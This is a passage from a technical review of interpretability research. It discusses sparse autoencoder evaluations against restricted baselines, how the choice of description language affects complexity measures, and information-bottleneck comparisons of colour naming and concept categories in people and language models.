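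When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. The features could therefore be recovered from the activations, but the other designs reconstructed the activations in other ways. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

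For language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones. They used three restrictions:

- The decoder's directions stay at their random starting values.
- The encoder's directions stay at their random starting values.
- The decoder's directions can move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their starting values.

Everything else trained as usual. The table gives the main comparison for Gemma 2 2B, where each autoencoder had 73,728 latents.

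| Evaluation | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can use a latent's description to predict whether the latent is active on a text. In the editing test, researchers change a city's latents to try to change one fact about the city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

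The restricted scores for reconstruction and editing come from the decoders whose directions could move a little. With completely fixed random directions, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58, and the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. A fixed encoder explained 0.60 of the variance, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. But the completely fixed decoder did as well as the trained one at predicting a concept from one latent, with both scoring 0.70 at an L0 of 225. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

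The phrase "near random" also understates how much the movable decoder can learn. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder can also learn when to activate each latent. These autoencoders are good evidence that a large restriction on what a dictionary can learn barely changes the scores, but not that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones.

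Shi and colleagues mention tests that distinguish trained autoencoders from restricted ones. When probes could use five latents instead of one, the restricted autoencoders scored 3% to 8% lower. Makelov and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed random decoder gave much worse control over GPT-2's answer than a trained one when the task was to name the right person in a sentence. The editing test is also uninformative at another layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, where both kinds of autoencoder score around 0.5.

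These results mainly weaken the claim that a latent must be a feature of the network because people can describe it, it predicts a concept or it helps to edit an answer. They don't show that the latents are useless for detecting or changing anything. They also suggest that comparisons between methods need a restricted baseline. For example, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder latents on a similar interpretability test, but that result alone can't establish that either is a real part of the network.

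Games provide a stronger test, because the state of the board is known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a transformer that predicts chess moves, and measured how well single latents identify properties of the board. According to Shi and colleagues, the best score was 0.48. Autoencoders trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.11, so the method detects something the network learned. But linear probes scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed much of the board information that the probes could recover.

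Common evaluations also give conflicting results. In SAEBench, a set of eight evaluations, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and interpretability for every design, but worsened absorption for all except Matryoshka autoencoders. David Chanin's 2026 audit of six of these evaluations, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, found that their rankings of different designs had an average correlation of 0.44. The correlation was 0.08 when the autoencoders differed in only one training setting. On artificial data, one evaluation ranked a dictionary of the true features, with their exact strengths, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Averaging such scores would hide the disagreement and would not show which dictionary to trust.

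### Does the answer depend on the language of description?

An explanation may be short only because someone chose a language that suits it. For example, a language with a symbol for an entire network could describe that network in one symbol.

The standard reply is that changing the language adds at most a constant to the Kolmogorov complexity K. If A and B are general-purpose programming languages, then for any object x

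K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The constant c is the length of an interpreter, a program in A that runs programs written in B. The same interpreter can run the shortest B program for any x, so c is the same for every x. The one-symbol language has no advantage in this comparison because its interpreter has to contain the whole network.

The inequality also holds in the other direction, with its own constant. If two objects' shortest descriptions differ in length by more than the sum of the two constants, both languages rank the objects the same way. If the difference is smaller, the ranking can reverse. For example, if each interpreter takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, the ranking can reverse when the difference is below 16,000 bits. The networks in Abudy and colleagues' experiments took fewer than 1,000 bits to describe, so their ranking could depend on the choice of language.

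A sparse autoencoder's dictionary works like an interpreter, because it translates a list of latents into activations. The 25,000-entry dictionary for GPT-2 takes 134 million bits to state. It saves about 4,000 bits per token compared with the raw activation, at some loss of accuracy, so the total description becomes shorter only after about 34,000 tokens. A researcher explaining the model's answer to a single prompt therefore can't ignore the dictionary's size.

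The guarantee also doesn't cover the restricted coding schemes that researchers use in practice. If one scheme can list only active neurons and another can list only active latents, the difference in description length grows with every token. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which Gauderis and colleagues point out makes it a poor model of human readers. They mention a newer measure, epiplexity, that assumes limited computing power.

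Bushnaq and colleagues ask what kind of description interpretability should make as short as possible. Their method, VPD, limits the choice by describing a network with parts that have the same form as its weights. They argue that transcoders' accounts of a network are hard to relate to its parameters because transcoders use functions of a different form.

Restricting the language this way rules out many convenient descriptions, but it doesn't make the bit count objective. VPD treats rank-one matrices as simple. A layer that copies its 768 inputs needs 768 such matrices, or about 1.2 million numbers, but it would be among the simplest layers in a language with a word for copying.

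Gauderis and colleagues instead include the reader in the calculation. By their parsimony criterion, a new description of a network is better than an old one if

decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity

A new description that saves 500 bits on components and wiring is an improvement for a reader who needs 300 extra bits to understand the new components, but not for one who needs 700. Under this criterion, the best description therefore depends on the reader. The criterion also compares upper bounds on the length of an explanation, so meeting it doesn't prove that the shortest possible explanation has become shorter.

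Nobody has a practical way to measure interpretation complexity. Gauderis and colleagues prove that researchers don't need to measure it if shorter codes always go to representations that are at least as easy to interpret, because any compression then meets the criterion. But choosing such a code requires knowing what people find easy to interpret, which is hard to measure. Bricken and colleagues tried to choose autoencoders by total information and failed, which suggests that an ordinary count of bits doesn't meet Gauderis and colleagues' condition.

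## Do language models balance brevity and detail as people do?

The words people use are some evidence of which codes suit them. A word such as "blue" covers many shades, which keeps the vocabulary small but loses detail. Researchers have measured how human languages balance vocabulary size against detail and compared this with the balance in language models, using both the names that models give to things and the vectors inside them.

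### The information bottleneck

Reconstruction error treats every detail of an input as worth keeping. The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, values only the details that help to predict a second variable. It looks for the code W that minimises

I(X; W) − β × I(W; Y)

where X is the input and Y is the variable that matters. I(X; W) is the mutual information between the input and the code, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The constant β sets how much a bit of information about Y is worth. Unlike in rate-distortion theory, nobody has to choose a measure of error, because it follows from the choice of Y.

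Suppose a mushroom picker finds four equally common kinds, two safe and two poisonous, and cares only about which are safe.

| Code | Bits about the kind | Bits about safety | Total with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word for safe kinds, one for poisonous kinds | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two words, each for one safe and one poisonous kind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A name for each kind | 2 | 1 | 0 |

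The second code has the lowest total. The third is just as simple but useless to the picker, and the fourth uses an extra bit on a distinction that doesn't matter. If β is below 1, using one word for everything is best, because a code never contains more information about Y than about X.

### Colour names in human languages

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) applied this to colour in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*. They combined the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, with data on American English.

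In their model, a speaker who sees a chip has a slightly blurred idea of its colour, and the listener has to reconstruct that idea from one word. The blur is a bell curve around the chip in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. A language's complexity is the mutual information between the chips and the words. Its accuracy is the information the words carry about the blurred colours. Each level of complexity has a highest possible accuracy, and these limits form a curve.

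All the languages lie near the curve. Their average deviation from the optimum was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory. That theory measures complexity by the size of the dictionary (the number of common colour terms), whereas the information bottleneck measures it by the amount of information in the messages. The best artificial systems also divided up the colours much as real languages do, and changing β alone reproduced much of the variation between languages.

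One weakness is that Zaslavsky and colleagues used the naming data themselves to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour. They guarded against circularity by testing each language with an estimate based on other languages. The result also held in later work that treated all colours as equally frequent. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the approach beyond colour.

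A language can be near the curve without balancing brevity and detail as people do. A language with one word for all colours lies on the curve, and so does one with a separate word for each chip. Real languages occupy a short stretch near the simple end, where β is between 1 and about 1.14. Comparing language models with people therefore requires measuring both how close the models come to the curve and where along it they fall.

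### Colour names in language models

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name colours from their numerical codes and reproduce some differences between English and Russian colour naming. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) tested 39 models on the 330 colour chips. Most models received each colour as three numbers for red, green and blue, and chose its name from a fixed list of English terms.

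The models varied widely, and many used simpler systems than English speakers do. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally came closer to English, though Llama 3.3 70B did poorly despite its size. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came closest. Every model did poorly when given the colours in CIELAB coordinates, which match human perception better. The models' colour knowledge therefore depends heavily on the format of the input.

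A model can name colours well by imitating English text, so Imel and Zaslavsky also used iterated learning with invented words. They randomly assigned between two and 14 of these words to the 330 colour chips, showed a model some examples and had it name every chip. They then used examples from its answers in the next prompt and repeated the process. The prompts referred only to "features" and never mentioned colour.

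The systems moved close to the curve within about four generations in all four models. Gemini 2.0 produced systems across the range of complexity found in human languages, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with simpler ones. The 14-word condition required the models to generalise from 84 examples, so part of the difference may come from how well they learn from long prompts, and newer models may do better.

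Imel and Zaslavsky interpret the result as a bias towards efficient compression that goes beyond copying the training data. The invented words rule out copying English names directly, but a model can recognise three numbers as a colour without being told, and its training text contains many such codes alongside colour names. In a second test, Gemini had to name circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. It struggled when the circles were given as pairs of numbers, but developed orderly categories when it saw images. Its success with colour numbers may therefore come partly from what it had learned about colours, even if the bias itself is general.

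### Networks that invent their own codes

Chaabouni and colleagues found in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) that communicating networks used long messages for frequent meanings when nothing penalised length. Suppose one meaning comes up 90% of the time and another 10%, and the two available messages have one and ten symbols. The average length is 1.9 symbols if the frequent meaning gets the short message and 9.1 if it gets the long one. Both codes are equally good if the loss counts only the listener's mistakes.

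Two years later, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) reported in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* that networks invent colour-naming systems close to the information bottleneck's limit. A speaker network saw one of the 330 chips and sent one word from a vocabulary of 1,024. A listener then had to pick that chip over another. The two findings are compatible because every message in the colour game was one word long and could not be shortened. The networks' codes were instead compact because they grouped the chips into a few categories.

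In 60 successful games, the networks' codes had a complexity of 0.84 to 2.8 bits, which is within the human range. The most successful networks used 2.68 bits and were right 98.8% of the time when the two chips were at least as far apart as the median pair. Codes made with a clustering algorithm could reach 100%, but only with at least 3.75 bits.

When Chaabouni and colleagues let the networks send increasingly continuous messages instead of separate words, the codes became more complex and eventually stopped being efficient. This is evidence that the earlier codes were compact largely because the networks had to use discrete words, rather than because networks tend to produce compact codes through any channel.

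Researchers disagree about which pressures are necessary. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier found that networks reached efficient, human-like systems most clearly when they both communicated and learned from earlier generations. In Imel and Zaslavsky's experiment, Gemini reached such systems without communicating, but it had already been trained on an enormous amount of human communication.

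### Why messages are indirect evidence

The speaker in the colour game receives a chip's exact coordinates. Its hidden layers could distinguish all 330 chips, which takes log₂(330) ≈ 8.4 bits, and still produce a message that carries only 2.8 bits. A message can't carry more information about a colour than the activations that produce it. Two colours that a network consistently names differently must therefore have different activations, but two colours with the same name may also have different activations, and the network may use that difference for something else.

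For the information bottleneck calculation, Chaabouni and colleagues chose the amount of colour blur following earlier work on people, rather than taking it from the networks. They used it only to score the finished codes. A good score means the words would suit a speaker with that kind of blur, whatever the network's activations look like.

The prompt also affects how much detail a language model gives. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used one prompt that allowed any everyday description and another that required a single word, ruling out names such as "blue-green" and modifiers such as "dark". A model that distinguishes light from dark blue internally would have to omit that distinction from its answer to the second prompt.

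### Human categories and clusters of embeddings

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025) examined the models' internal representations instead. They used data from three classic psychology studies (Rosch 1973, 1975; McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978) covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. In these studies, people rated how typical each item was of its category. They consider a robin, for example, a more typical bird than a penguin.

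The researchers compared these data with more than 40 models, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and BERT, as well as older word vectors such as Word2Vec. They took each word's embedding from the input layer, where it doesn't depend on context, and activations from later layers as the model processed sentences such as "This is a robin." They then used the k-means algorithm to group items with similar vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories.

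Shani and colleagues found that the clusters matched human categories better than chance, scoring about 0.55 overall on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score depends strongly on the layer. At the input layer, BERT-large scored between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three datasets, and Qwen1.5-72B scored below 0.03 on all of them. In OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 early in training, then improved slowly.

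To test typicality, they measured how similar each item's vector is to the vector for its category name, and correlated this with people's ratings. The table shows the results for Rosch's 1975 ratings, the largest set.

| Model | Input layer | Layer whose clusters best match human categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.349 | (no later layers) |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| BERT-large | 0.275 | 0.148 |
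| Llama 3 70B | 0.161 | 0.023 |
| Phi-2 | 0.044 | 0.142 |

Most correlations were weak, and they were usually weakest in models trained to predict the next token. Shani and colleagues also conclude that the layers that separate categories best are systematically worse at capturing typicality. Their figures for the 1975 ratings hardly support this, since the correlation fell in 15 of the 30 models with results for both layers, rose in 13 and stayed the same in two.

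A weak correlation also doesn't mean that a model lacks information about typicality, since a probe trained on people's ratings might still find it.

### Does a lower score mean better concepts?

Shani and colleagues measured the balance between brevity and detail with one number:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is how many bits an item's category gives about which item it is. If 48 items form eight groups of six, complexity is log₂(48) − log₂(6) = 3 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. With β = 1, the models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour statistical compression, while people keep richer and more flexible concepts.

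The method itself makes this result likely, because k-means is designed to find the groups with the lowest distortion. For example, if four items have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1, 5 and 6, k-means might group neighbours together, while people might group 0 with 5 and 1 with 6 because of a property the embedding doesn't capture.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
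| k-means: 0 and 1, 5 and 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| People: 0 and 5, 1 and 6 | 1 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| Everything together | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The human grouping gets a much worse score, but this shows only that people didn't sort by the embedding. It would score worse than the k-means grouping at any positive β because both have the same complexity. If the researchers measured the human categories' distortion with other vectors, the two distortions would not be on the same scale.

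The best number of groups also depends on β and on the scale of the vectors. Dividing all four numbers by ten leaves their relative positions unchanged but divides the distortion by 100. Putting all four in one group then gives the lowest L, 0.065, compared with about 1.003 for the k-means groups.

Complexity has a similar problem because it depends on how evenly the items are spread over the groups. Eight groups of six items have a complexity of 3 bits, but one group of 41 and seven groups of one have a complexity of only 1.0 bits. The psychologists chose how many items to include in each category, so the complexity of the human categories partly reflects the design of their studies.

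A lower L also wasn't reliably associated with better performance. Among 13 models, the correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.20, which is not statistically significant. Gemma 2 9B had the worst L and the best MMLU score. With only 13 models, though, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be significant.

The differences between models are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. Encoder models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once, had lower L than models that predict the next token, but they matched human categories better, including in comparisons that controlled for training data. If a low L meant sacrificing human-like meaning for compression, encoders should have matched human categories less well.

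The answer can also depend on the measure used. In *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026), nine theories of concepts gave different results on the same categorisation data.

The colour studies offer a fairer comparison because they score people and models in the same space, based on human perception. An equivalent test for categories would score both the human groups and the models' clusters using people's similarity judgments, then again using the models' embeddings. If the models' clusters had lower distortion at the same complexity even in the human space, that would be much stronger evidence that models compress more efficiently than people.
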